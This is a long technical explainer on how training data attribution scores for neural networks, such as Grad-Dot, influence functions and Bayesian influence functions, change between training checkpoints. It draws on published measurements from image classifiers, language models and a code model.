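$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta \ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta \ell_i|}$$

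where $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in loss on token $i$. It is 0 if all the losses move in the same direction and 1 if the changes cancel completely. Applied to the two training gradients of the regression, the same formula gives 0 at the start, 0.5 at θ = 1.5 and 1 at θ = 2. In the language models, $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 early in training, when the overall loss abruptly began to fall more slowly. The gradients of individual tokens were strongly opposed even at the start, and became more so at the same time. Mircea and colleagues did not compute attribution scores, but with such opposed gradients, scores of both signs should be common for most of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

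In the two-class digit classifier, the errors cannot change sign, because a probability never passes 0 or 1, so a score changes sign only if the similarity does. With three or more classes, the sign can change even if the kernel is fixed. Suppose the classifier sorts ones, fours and sevens, and at first mistakes both a test image of a seven and a training image of a one for fours. It gives each image a probability of 0.8 for four and 0.1 for each of the other two digits. If the kernel acts equally and separately on the three outputs, the score is proportional to the inner product of the two images' errors, which is 0.46. The score is positive because training on the image of a one makes the classifier less likely to mistake the seven for a four.

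Later, the classifier gives each image a probability of 0.5 for its correct digit, 0.1 for four and 0.4 for the remaining digit. The inner product is now −0.39. Most of the wrong probability on each image now goes to the other image's digit instead of to four, so training on the image of a one raises the probability that the classifier labels the seven as a one.

### How fast the kernel changes

For an infinitely wide network with suitable initial parameters and a very small learning rate, the kernel hardly changes during training, so all the drift in Grad-Dot comes from the errors. The kernels of real networks change more. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the kernels of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They measured the distance between two kernel matrices as one minus their cosine similarity,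 then divided it by the time between the checkpoints to get a speed.

The kernel changed rapidly for the first two or three epochs, then at a slower, roughly constant rate that never reached zero. A falling learning rate could have explained the slowdown in some of these runs, but a run with a constant learning rate showed the same pattern. To find out whether the early change was useful, Fort and colleagues froze the kernel at different epochs and continued training. Freezing it after three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less of the error with the initial kernel. By epoch 30 to 90 of 200, depending on the network and dataset, freezing made almost no difference to the final accuracy.

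Like a drift curve, these speeds do not show how far the kernel eventually moves. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares checkpoints far apart in the training of small image classifiers. The kernel changed a great deal up to about iteration 2,000. After that, its distance from any reference checkpoint grew for a while and then levelled off, so it was still moving, but within a narrow region that Zhou and colleagues call a cone. This movement still mattered, because networks performed better the later they froze the kernel, even after iteration 2,000. They also give a counterexample in which the kernel kept evolving and no separate phases appeared.

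*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports that, in an 800-epoch run of a vision transformer, the kernel changed sharply over the first 50 epochs and looked virtually identical from epoch 219 onwards. But the kernel covered only ten training points, which gives 55 distinct similarities, all from a single run.

The kernel can keep changing while accuracy stays flat. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) examines grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. The paper cites earlier measurements in which the kernel changed noticeably before that improvement began. The kernel also changed during this delay in the paper's own experiments, where its alignment with the correct labels rose steadily in some runs and rose and fell in others.

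Fine-tuning seems to change the kernel much less. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters for ten epochs and compared the kernel after each epoch with the initial one. The cosine similarity was usually above 0.99, and it was at least 0.985 even when they updated all the parameters. The lowest value, 0.96, came after the first epoch of one run, and it rose to 0.999 after the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that moderate fine-tuning only slightly disturbs a well-trained model. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a similar finding by Ren and Danica Sutherland that the relative effect of learning one input on other inputs stays roughly stable while a language model is being fine-tuned.

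Even with cosines this high, attribution scores can change. At a cosine of 0.99, the part of the new kernel perpendicular to the old one still has 14% of the new kernel's length. A kernel matrix also includes each example's similarity to itself, which is often large, so the smaller similarities between different examples could change order without much effect on the cosine. The scores would change even if the kernel stayed fixed, because fine-tuning reduces the errors on some new examples faster than on others.

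To find out which cause dominates, a developer can compute the scores a third time, using the errors from the new checkpoint and the kernel from the old one. If these scores match the new checkpoint's scores, the drift comes mainly from the change in errors.

### Scores as covariances

Errors and similarities can change gradually, but networks often learn in recognisable stages. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that scores should change in characteristic ways between stages, such as peaking sharply or changing sign. They use a different score, the Bayesian influence function, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted to single checkpoints of neural networks in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*.

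The Bayesian influence function replaces the single trained model with a probability distribution over parameters, called the posterior:

$$p(\theta) \propto \varphi(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_j \beta_j L(z_j;\theta)\Big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is a prior distribution and $\beta_j$ is the weight of training example $j$, normally 1. Parameters with a low training loss are more probable. Raising the weight of example $i$ shifts probability towards parameters that fit it well. If those parameters also tend to fit the test example well, the expected test loss falls. The rate at which it changes is exactly

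$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L_{test}]}{\partial \beta_i} = -\mathrm{Cov}(L_i, L_{test})$$

Kreer and colleagues use this negative covariance as the score, as do Lee and colleagues, so a negative value in their work means that the example is helpful. Here, helpful examples have positive scores, so the score is $\mathrm{Cov}(L_i, L_{test})$, and the results below have their signs reversed to match.

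To score a particular checkpoint, Kreer and colleagues replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on that checkpoint's parameters, which keeps the distribution near them. They then sample from this distribution by taking gradient steps on the training data, adding random noise to each step and pulling the parameters back towards the checkpoint. They record the losses at every step. Two examples get a high score if their losses rise and fall together, and computing the score doesn't require inverting a Hessian.

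There is a close connection to the influence function. If the losses are almost linear in the sampled region and the distribution is Gaussian, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(L_i, L_{test}) \approx g_{test}^{\top}\,(H_{sum} + \gamma I)^{-1} g_i$$

where $H_{sum}$ is the Hessian of the summed training loss and $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull. This is the damped influence function, with $\gamma$ as the damping.

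When the losses are not linear, the covariance depends on more than their gradients. In the one-parameter regression with a flat prior, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1/2. The losses on A and B each have a covariance of 1/8 with the test loss, so both points are scored as helpful, which agrees with retraining. Grad-Dot and the influence function gave both points a score of zero.

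Kreer and colleagues warn that the usual guarantees for this sampler may not hold for neural networks, which could bias the scores. The scores also depend on how strongly the sampler weights the training loss and how firmly it pulls the parameters back, and there is no rigorous way to choose either setting.

### Peaks and sign changes between phases

Suppose the posterior has most of its probability in two separate regions, or phases, $U$ and $V$. In the digit classifier, $U$ might contain parameters that recognise only coarse shapes, and $V$ parameters that also use finer strokes. Let $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ be the phases' probabilities, and $\mu$ the average loss on an example in a given phase. The covariance then splits into

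$$\underbrace{\pi_U \mathrm{Cov}_U + \pi_V \mathrm{Cov}_V}_{\text{within phases}} \;+\; \underbrace{\pi_U \pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{test,U}-\mu_{test,V})}_{\text{between phases}}$$

The within-phase part is an average of the scores that each phase would give alone. If those scores differ, the overall score changes as one phase replaces the other. The between-phase part is large only during the transition, because $\pi_U\pi_V$ is greatest when the two phases are equally probable.

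Suppose that moving from $U$ to $V$ lowers the average loss on a training example by 1 and on the test example by 2, and that the covariance within each phase is −0.1. With 99% of the probability in $U$, the between-phase part is about 0.02 and the score is −0.08. At the midpoint, the between-phase part is 0.5 and the score is 0.4. With 99% in $V$, the score is −0.08 again. The score has peaked and changed sign twice, although the covariance within each phase stayed constant. If the transition had lowered one loss and raised the other, the score would have had a trough instead. Lee and colleagues infer that the examples with the largest peaks or troughs are those whose losses differ most between the two phases.

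Singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of models whose loss does not have a single, well-defined minimum, gives a reason to expect such transitions. To a first approximation, the posterior favours the phase with the lowest value of $nL + \lambda\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the average loss and $\lambda$ measures the complexity of the solution. With little data, the posterior can favour a simple phase despite its higher loss. If a more complex phase has a loss lower by 0.01 and a $\lambda$ higher by 5, the posterior switches to it at about 4,200 examples.

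### A network that learns a family tree

Lee and colleagues first tested the predictions on a small linear network with two layers of weights. It learned to match eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow, a penguin and a pine, with 15 features. The objects form a hierarchy that separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then individual species.

Saxe and colleagues, who introduced this model in 2019, showed why it learns the broad distinctions first. The network's grasp of each pattern in the data follows an S-shaped curve, which reaches its halfway point at roughly

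$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s}{g_0}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the pattern in the data, $g_0$ is its strength in the untrained network and $\tau$ sets the time scale. A pattern half as strong takes about twice as long to learn, and broad distinctions are the strongest patterns because they involve the most objects.

The dog's score for the sparrow was positive while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, because the dog and the sparrow share animal features. It became negative while the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. The dog's score for the cat followed the same course later, peaking around epoch 3,000 and bottoming out around epoch 6,000. Each score was lowest when the network's internal representations of the dog and the other object were separating. If a score summed these effects over training, much of the early help and later harm would cancel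 out.

To check the scores, Lee and colleagues retrained the network without the dog and tracked the losses on the other objects throughout. They also used the equations of gradient descent to derive the effect of giving the dog slightly less weight. Both methods gave curves similar to those of the Bayesian scores. So did influence functions with damping, which confirms that the changes of sign are not peculiar to the Bayesian method. But the agreement with retraining looks a little better than it should, because Lee and colleagues chose the sampler settings for the main comparison that correlated best with the retraining results. The best settings generally pulled the parameters strongly towards the checkpoint and used small steps, which are also the conditions under which the Bayesian score is closest to a first-order score.

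They then removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in training, and added up the change in the other losses during each window. Removing it around epoch 3,000 raised the cat's loss most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 lowered the cat's loss most, as the scores had predicted. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier. This is good evidence that the scores capture when an example matters. But each measurement stops at the end of its window, when the runs with and without the dog have had little time to diverge, so it does not show how much of the effect lasts.

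### Brackets and repeated text in language models

The same paper reports sign changes and peaks in the scores for Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model with public checkpoints. Lee and colleagues sorted tokens into classes by their role in a text and averaged the scores between classes. Here they used correlations instead of covariances because examples with highly variable losses can dominate a covariance.

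One class consisted of tokens that complete a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, a model can predict "Lovelace" by copying it from the earlier passage. Researchers call this ability induction. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, specialise in it. The scores between induction tokens began to rise at about step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then fell. An earlier study of the Pythia models found that the induction circuit strengthens and weakens at about the same times.

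On average, opening and closing brackets and other paired delimiters helped each other very early in training. Their scores soon turned negative, as the model learned to tell opening delimiters from closing ones. But when Lee and colleagues separated the types of bracket, they found that opening and closing curly, square and angle brackets could help each other as training went on, while round ones did not.

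The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the onset of induction in detail, so Lee and colleagues trained another Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. They scored it on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. The scores between tokens in the repeated halves rose sharply and then levelled off, while those for the other tokens barely changed. The induction heads began to form just before the rise.

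These results show that scores and abilities change together, but the timing could be a coincidence. Lee and colleagues therefore intervened in the training of a transformer with 3 million parameters. In each 15,000-step run, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during one 500-step window. (They mention five runs but list six windows, starting at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000.) In a control run without the extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000.

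Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed induction or prevented it from forming properly. In the window from step 2,000, it made little difference to the timing, and in later windows it brought induction forward, to about step 5,000 at the earliest. In the control run, the scores between induction tokens had risen slowly for the first 2,000 steps and faster after that, so they gave a fair indication of when extra weight would help. All the runs had the same initial parameters and data order, so the differences clearly came from the timing of the extra weight. The runs were not repeated from other starting points, so it is hard to know how much the best window would vary between training runs.

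### Bayesian phases and gradient descent

Lee and colleagues say the main theoretical gap is between Bayesian learning and training by gradient descent. In the Bayesian account, a transition happens because more data shifts probability from one region of parameters to another. In ordinary training, a single set of parameters moves step by step, often over the same data, and the model is never half in one phase and half in the other.

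The sampler does not fully close this gap. It explores only the neighbourhood of a checkpoint, and a strong pull toward that checkpoint may keep it inside one phase. The measured scores would then miss the between-phase part of the covariance, and a peak would need another explanation, such as a rapid change in the errors or the kernel. In the family-tree network, the curves derived from gradient descent show the same sign changes, and their derivation does not use a posterior. Like the regression, they show that a score can change sign because the model has learned what two examples have in common but not yet how they differ.

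## How much rankings have been found to change between checkpoints

Several studies have measured drift directly. Xing and colleagues did so for the code model mentioned earlier.

### A code model at five checkpoints

Xing and colleagues trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of source code. They then took the checkpoints at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 billion tokens and scored the same 20,000 code samples at each, 2,000 from each of ten programming languages. The model had not trained on any of these samples. The score of a sample $x$ is the fall in loss on a validation set $D$ after one training step on that sample:

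$$a(x) = L(D;\theta) - L(D;\theta_x)$$

Here $\theta$ are the parameters at the checkpoint and $\theta_x$ are the parameters after the step. With plain gradient descent and a small step, this would be Grad-Dot times the learning rate. The validation sets came from seven programming benchmarks, with at most 200 problems each.

The scores did carry useful information. Xing and colleagues found that the final checkpoint generally did better on the benchmarks when they continued training it on the better-scoring half of the samples than on the worse-scoring half.

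The table shows how well the rankings from different checkpoints agreed. The middle column divides the later token count by the earlier one.

| Checkpoints (billions of tokens) | Growth in training | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | 2 times | 0.56 |
| 20 and 60 | 3 times | 0.37 |
| 20 and 80 | 4 times | 0.29 |
| 20 and 100 | 5 times | 0.26 |
| 60 and 80 | 1.33 times | 0.60 |
| 80 and 100 | 1.25 times | 0.69 |

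These are large changes. If the scores were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.26 would mean that 59% of the samples in the top half at 20 billion tokens were still there at 100 billion, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.69, the figure would be 75%.

Changing the validation task can alter the ranking even more. At the final checkpoint, the scores for DS-1000, a set of data science problems, had correlations of −0.11, −0.38 and −0.26 with the scores for three versions of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The table presumably uses each sample's average score over all seven validation sets, in which case the tasks with the most widely spread scores affect the ranking most. For Python samples, the standard deviation of the scores was more than twice as large on DS-1000 as on the Python version of HumanEval, so changes in the scores for a few tasks could explain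 much of what the table shows.

Comparing ranks at least avoids the problem of scale. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also avoids comparing the absolute sizes of scores from different checkpoints. It tests at each checkpoint which of two versions of a training response is more closely tied to the target loss, then checks whether the difference persists.

### Lasting drift and passing variation

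Xing and colleagues do not report a noise ceiling. They repeated their filtering experiment several times, including the scoring, but they report only the benchmark results, not the agreement between repeated scores. The low correlations could therefore reflect either lasting drift or scores that fluctuate from one stretch of training to the next.

The correlations themselves give a hint. Suppose that the scores at each checkpoint consist of a drifting signal plus independent noise, and that the drift in one interval is unrelated to the drift in the next. Multiplying the correlation between 20 and 80 billion tokens by the one between 80 and 100 billion counts the noise at 80 billion twice. The direct correlation between 20 and 100 billion doesn't include that noise at all. Dividing the product by the direct correlation therefore gives the reliability of the scores at 80 billion tokens:

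$$\frac{0.29 \times 0.69}{0.26} \approx 0.77$$

The same calculation for 60 billion tokens, 0.37 × 0.60 / 0.29, also gives 0.77. If the reliability is 0.77 at every checkpoint, the corrected correlation between 80 and 100 billion tokens is about 0.90 instead of 0.69. Between 20 and 100 billion, it is only 0.34. Noise could then explain most of the disagreement between the last two checkpoints, but little of the disagreement between the first and the last.

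This estimate is rough because a part of the ranking that never drifts would produce the same pattern even without noise. Scoring the samples again a few hundred steps after each checkpoint would help distinguish the two.

*MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024), which uses the same kind of one-step score to select training data for language models, tested whether batch size affects the scores. It computed them from steps on single samples, then estimated them again from steps on batches of 16, using a regression to separate the individual effects. It concluded that batch size makes little difference as long as the model is in the same state. This suggests that the scores are not an artifact of how they were computed, but it doesn't show how much they would differ in a second training run.

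### Whether rankings settle late in training

In the code model, agreement between rankings from checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart rose from 0.56 early in training to 0.69 at the end. Xing and colleagues conclude that the rankings become more consistent as the model's parameters stabilise.

A falling learning rate is unlikely to be the main explanation for this result. It could have this effect by itself, since smaller steps change the parameters less between checkpoints, but Xing and colleagues kept the learning rate constant for most of the run. Their schedule does end with a decay, which could have affected the last checkpoint. The result also fits Fort and colleagues' finding that the kernel changes more slowly as training continues at a constant learning rate.

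Whether the rankings settle depends partly on how one measures training time. The step from 20 to 40 billion tokens doubles the training so far, while the step from 80 to 100 billion adds only a quarter. In the table, the correlation falls steadily as the ratio between the two checkpoints' token counts rises, from 0.69 at a ratio of 1.25 to 0.26 at a ratio of 5. The rankings may therefore have changed by a similar amount with each doubling of training. A developer who plans to train on another 20 billion tokens can still reuse late scores more safely than early ones.

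Results for small classifiers are more mixed. In *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, Xu and Wu (2025) divided training into early, middle and late stages at the points where the loss departed most from a smooth curve. They estimated each example's effect within each stage, then compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation. The models were a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of eight units each. The tasks were predicting income from personal data (Adult), sorting posts about PC and Mac hardware (20 Newsgroups), and distinguishing 1s from 7s (MNIST) or the letter A from B (EMNIST). The figures are averages over 16 random seeds.

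| Model and data | Early and middle | Early and late | Middle and late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Adult | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression, 20 Newsgroups | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression, EMNIST | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Neural network, Adult | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Neural network, 20 Newsgroups | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
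| Neural network, MNIST | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Neural network, EMNIST | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

Kendall's correlation is usually lower than Spearman's for the same pair of rankings, so these numbers look worse than they are when compared directly with the code model's. If the scores are jointly normal, a Kendall correlation of 0.18 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.27, and 0.70 corresponds to about 0.88.

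In every row, the early and late stages agree least, as they would if the rankings kept drifting. The middle and late stages agree better than the early and middle ones on Adult, but worse on MNIST. The drop on MNIST is largest for the neural network, where the correlation is 0.56 between the early and middle stages and 0.20 between the middle and late ones. The 0.20 has a standard deviation of 0.25 across seeds, so the late ranking varied a lot between runs. Telling a 1 from a 7 is easy, and by the late stage most examples probably had so little effect that their order was close to arbitrary.

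The logistic regression results also suggest that rankings can change a lot while the kernel stays fixed. In that model, the kernel (the similarity between two examples) is the inner product of their inputs, which training cannot change. Even so, the model's early and late rankings on MNIST had a correlation of only 0.15, slightly lower than the neural network's.

Xu and Wu's scores do not measure quite the same thing as Xing and colleagues' scores, however. Let $E(t)$ be the rise in test loss at time $t$ from leaving an example out since the start of training. The score for a stage running from $t_1$ to $t_2$ is

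$$E(t_2) - E(t_1)$$

A stage's score is the change during that stage in the effect of leaving the example out, so it includes the after-effects of leaving it out earlier. Suppose leaving an image out raises the test loss by 0.10 by the end of the early stage, but the model later learns most of what it missed from other images, and the difference shrinks to 0.02. The image then scores 0.10 in the early stage and a total of −0.08 in the other two, even though training on it may never have done harm. Such recoveries lower the correlation between early and late stages, so the table probably reflects both drift and fading.

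Xu and Wu found Kendall correlations of 0.72 to 0.89 between scores from the middle stage and scores for the whole run, and suggest that analysing mid-training may be enough. Some of this agreement arises because the whole-run score is the sum of the three stage scores, so any stage would agree with it to some extent.

Yu and colleagues tested indirectly whether scores change late in training, by examining how often they need to be refreshed. Between steps 40,000 and 50,000 of training a 410-million-parameter model, they selected new data every 10,000, 5,000 or 2,500 steps. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 45.8%, 45.7% and 45.6%, respectively. They suggest that which data are most useful to the model may not change dramatically within 5,000 steps. But the standard errors were about 1.4 points, so the test could easily have missed a small benefit from fresher scores.

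### Harmful examples keep their place best

A rank correlation gives no special weight to the examples that matter most, so Xing and colleagues also looked at the extremes. They called a sample negative at a given checkpoint if its score was below the average there. Of the samples that were negative at 20 billion tokens, 69% were still negative at 100 billion.

They then counted only samples at least half a standard deviation below the average, which raised the share. The paper gives the new figure as 79% in one place and 0.88 in another. Positive samples were less consistent. Over the shorter interval from 40 to 100 billion tokens, 68% stayed positive, and the stricter cut-off raised this only to 73%.

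Some of this is expected, because a sample far below the average has to change more to cross it than one just below. Extreme scores would therefore look more consistent even if all scores drifted equally. The percentages should also be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If a few very helpful samples pull up the average, more than half of all samples lie below it at every checkpoint. More than half of the samples that are negative at one checkpoint would then be negative at another, even if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Neither point obviously explains why the cut-off made more difference for harmful samples than for helpful ones.

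Xu and Wu's search for mislabelled images gives similar evidence. They flipped the labels of 25 images in a small training set of 1s and 7s, then scored the images over one epoch at a time. With the small neural network, the 25 lowest-scoring images included an average of 20.3 mislabelled ones in the first epoch, 20.5 in a middle epoch and 21.3 in the last. On average, at least 16.6 of the mislabelled images must therefore have been among the lowest 25 in both the first and last epochs. On the same digits with correct labels, the correlation between the network's early and late rankings was only 0.18.

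The timing mattered more for a convolutional network, where the first epoch's scores found 18.4 of the 25 flipped labels and the last epoch's found 23.6. In a logistic regression with 51 flipped labels, the first epoch's scores did better, finding 47.9 compared with 42.9 for the last epoch's. The best epoch for finding bad labels seems to depend on the model and on how many labels are wrong. Badly mislabelled images, however, stood out throughout training.

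In another experiment, Xu and Wu left out each of 256 examples for one epoch at a time over 20 epochs and measured the change in loss. They classed 65% to 98% of the examples as stable, depending on the model and dataset. They based this largely on whether an example's standardised effect showed a significant upward or downward trend. An example can lack a clear trend over 20 noisy measurements and still change rank many times, particularly if its effect is small, so these percentages don't necessarily conflict with the low correlations between stages.

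These results suggest that when filtering data, it is less risky to discard clearly harmful examples using old scores than to keep choosing the best examples from an old ranking. The evidence that harmful examples differ from others in this way comes from one code model and a few very small classifiers.

### Which texts matter early and late

Some of the drift has a recognisable direction. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025) examines it for whole sources of text. Its score is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. At every training step, the method divides the change in validation loss among the examples in the batch, according to what each would add to different subsets of the others. It then sums each example's shares over the run.

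The experiment used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model design, trained on the uncopyrighted parts of the Pile, a public collection of texts from many sources. The validation data was a single mathematical text. Over the first 10,000 training steps, scientific papers from the ArXiv preprint server contributed far more than their share of the training data. Each source's share of the total contribution changed rapidly at first and then stabilised. General web pages helped for the first few steps but soon became harmful, and their contribution ended up close to zero. The paper's explanation is that general text teaches basic grammar and common knowledge, which become less relevant once the model moves on to specialised subjects.

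The later stability may be partly due to the method, though. The paper's description suggests that the shares are cumulative. If so, each new step adds to a larger total and can shift the shares less, and the share of a source that stops contributing will drift towards zero. Totals for whole sources also cannot show whether individual web pages kept their ranks. The first version of *Data Shapley in One Training Run* states that general text matters early "regardless of the downstream tasks", but the stage analysis covers only that one mathematical text.

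Yu and colleagues describe a similar shift away from general narrative in their 1-billion-parameter model. At step 10,000, the highest-ranked of 80,000 samples was a retelling of a biblical story. Samples ranked highly later in training included a Wikipedia passage about American football, a text on critical thinking in higher education and a web page about forklift training.

The biblical story had dropped to rank 6,376 by step 20,000. The football passage fell from rank 2 at step 20,000 to rank 22,998 by step 30,000, while the text on critical thinking fell only from rank 3 to rank 452 over the following 10,000 steps. These examples are hand-picked, and samples chosen because they rank near the top have little room to move except down. Even after falling, all three were still in the top 30%. If the rankings at different checkpoints were unrelated, their average rank would be about 40,000.

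The two language-model studies also cover different periods of training. Yu and colleagues trained for about 25 billion tokens, with roughly 5 billion between checkpoints, so most of their run came before Xing and colleagues' first checkpoint at 20 billion. Xing and colleagues' table for the code model therefore leaves out the early period, when the kernel usually changes fastest.

### Old scores or predicted scores

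Scoring a sample takes a training step and a pass over the validation data, about 2.5 seconds on one GPU for Yu and colleagues' larger model. That is too slow for billions of samples, so they trained a small language model, BERT, to predict the scores from the text. They updated it every 10,000 steps with newly measured scores, and by step 40,000 its predictions had a Spearman correlation of about 0.7 with the measured scores. Predictors trained only once, on scores from step 10,000 or step 50,000 of a model trained on random data, stayed below 0.5.

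Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's preferences keep changing. Drift is probably part of the reason, but the predictors also differed in other ways. The refreshed predictor learned from 20,000 additional scores at each update, so it had more data as well as newer data. It also tracked a model trained on selected text, while the fixed predictors learned from a model trained on random text. And a predictor fitted at step 10,000 could not yet be out of date at that step. If its correlation was below 0.5 then, much of the shortfall was ordinary prediction error.

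Prediction worked much worse for code. Xing and colleagues trained a similar small model, RoBERTa, on up to 80,000 scores measured at the final checkpoint, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.16 with the measured scores. In a separate training run, selecting data with such predictions was not significantly better than choosing at random. Scores measured at 20 billion tokens, 80 billion tokens before the final checkpoint, had a correlation of 0.26 with the final scores. So for samples a developer has already scored, an old measurement may be a better guide to the current ranking than a new prediction.

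## How long an old score predicts the effect of removing an example

A developer who keeps the scores from epoch 10 usually wants to predict how well the model would classify the misread seven if training continued without a particular image. Two different changes, both called fading, can make that prediction less accurate. The effect of leaving an image out may shrink as the model learns the same thing from other images, or the old scores may stop matching the effects, however large or small those effects are.

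If every effect shrinks by the same proportion, the old scores correlate with the effects as well as before. The correlation falls only if some effects shrink faster than others, grow, or change sign in ways that the old scores did not predict. This section uses "fading" to mean only this loss of accuracy, though Schioppa and colleagues also write that influence itself fades.

### One missed step on a quadratic loss

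Suppose the loss is quadratic in a single parameter, with curvature $h$, and the developer leaves an image out of one training step. The parameter ends that step slightly away from where it would have been. Call the gap a nudge, $\delta$. The nudge changes the next gradient by $h\delta$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ turns it into

$$\delta_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,\delta_t$$

If $\eta h$ is 0.1, each step keeps 90% of the nudge, and after 50 steps about 0.5% is left. If the loss curves downwards and $\eta h$ is −0.1, each step enlarges the nudge by 10%, and after 50 steps it is about 117 times its original size.

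With many parameters, each direction of curvature has its own factor, and this can change the ranking. In the earlier comparison of Grad-Dot and the influence function, the test gradient is (2, −1), the curvatures are 1 and 10, and the two images have gradients (1, −3) and (2, 0), so their Grad-Dot scores are 5 and 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies the two parts of a nudge by 0.99 and 0.9. If the test gradient stays the same, the effects of missing one step are 1.2 and 2.4 after 50 further steps, in the same units as the scores. The first image's effect has shrunk more, and the order reversed after five steps.

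In real networks, training enlarges small parameter changes along some directions and shrinks them along others. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, differentiated through the whole training of a small digit classifier with 4,810 parameters to calculate how a tiny change to the initial parameters would affect the final ones. Training magnified the change along about 500 directions, left it almost untouched along about 3,000 and shrank it along about 750. Moving the parameters along the untouched directions had virtually no effect on predictions for ordinary digits. A training image's gradient should therefore have only a small component along those directions, so most of the image's effect probably lies along directions that training stretches or shrinks.

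### The term that a sum of gradients leaves out

By 2023, several studies had found that influence scores in deep networks poorly predicted the effects of retraining. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) also reported that, on the large image collection ImageNet, even the effects measured by retraining could be noisy. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) argued that the scores estimate something other than the effect of retraining. Schioppa and colleagues examined the assumptions behind the scores to explain the poor predictions, and concluded that the problems with most of these assumptions could be fixed.

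Convexity was one such assumption. They proved that if training has reached a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible, a slightly reweighted loss also has such a point nearby, even if the loss is not convex. But training on the reweighted loss may not reach that point, so they followed the training steps instead.

Let $\varepsilon$ be extra weight on the loss of example $i$, and let $u_t$ be the rate at which the parameters after $t$ steps change as $\varepsilon$ increases. For stochastic gradient descent, their result is

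$$u_T = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\, g_{i,t} \;-\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t H_t\, u_t$$

where $g_{i,t}$ is the example's gradient at step $t$ and $H_t$ is the Hessian of that step's batch loss. The sum with the Hessians is the dependence between steps that the usual path score leaves out. Written one step at a time, the same result is $u_{t+1} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,u_t - \eta_t g_{i,t}$, and unrolling it gives

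$$u_T = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,\big[(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\big]\,g_{i,t}$$

Each gradient is multiplied by a product of curvature terms, one for each later step. This is the same as in the quadratic example, except that the curvature can differ from step to step.

Omitting this term can change the total a lot. If the example gives the same push at each of 50 steps, a plain sum comes to 50 times that push. With $\eta h$ at 0.1, the true total is about 10 times the push, because the effects of the earlier pushes have mostly decayed. With $\eta h$ at −0.1, it is about 1,164 times the push.

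An old Grad-Dot score uses the old gradients and ignores these products. The influence function also uses the old curvature and assumes that training continues indefinitely. If the curvature is positive in every direction and the learning rate is small enough, the repeated pushes add up to the inverse Hessian times the gradient. If the developer leaves the same two images out of every step instead of just one step, Grad-Dot ranks them correctly on this quadratic loss for the first ten steps, and the influence function ranks them correctly from the eleventh step on. An influence score can therefore become more accurate with further training if the gradients and curvature don't change.

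### Why exponential growth is a problem

A score predicts a change in loss by assuming that the parameters move in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Schioppa and colleagues therefore asked how far the original and reweighted runs could separate. Let $S$ be the sum of the learning rates over all steps. They proved that

$$\|\theta_{\varepsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\| \le C\varepsilon S\left(1+e^{2AS}\right)$$

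where $C$ limits how much the reweighting can change the gradient, and $A$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the parameters move. At each step, the gap grows by at most the new push plus $\eta A$ times its current size. Repeated growth by a factor of $1+\eta A$ gives the exponential.

A first-order prediction can hold even when the effect of a weight change grows exponentially, because over any fixed number of smooth training steps, a sufficiently small change $\varepsilon$ has a nearly proportional effect. But removing an example changes its weight by a fixed amount, and the part of the response that depends on $\varepsilon^2$ typically grows faster than the proportional part. The prediction fails once the two runs are far enough apart that the curvature differs between them.

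Removing one example from a large dataset is a tiny perturbation, but its small size keeps an old score accurate for less time than one might expect. If the perturbation starts at a thousandth of the size at which the curvature changes appreciably, and grows by 10% a step, it reaches that size in about 72 steps. Making it ten times smaller delays this by only about 24 steps.

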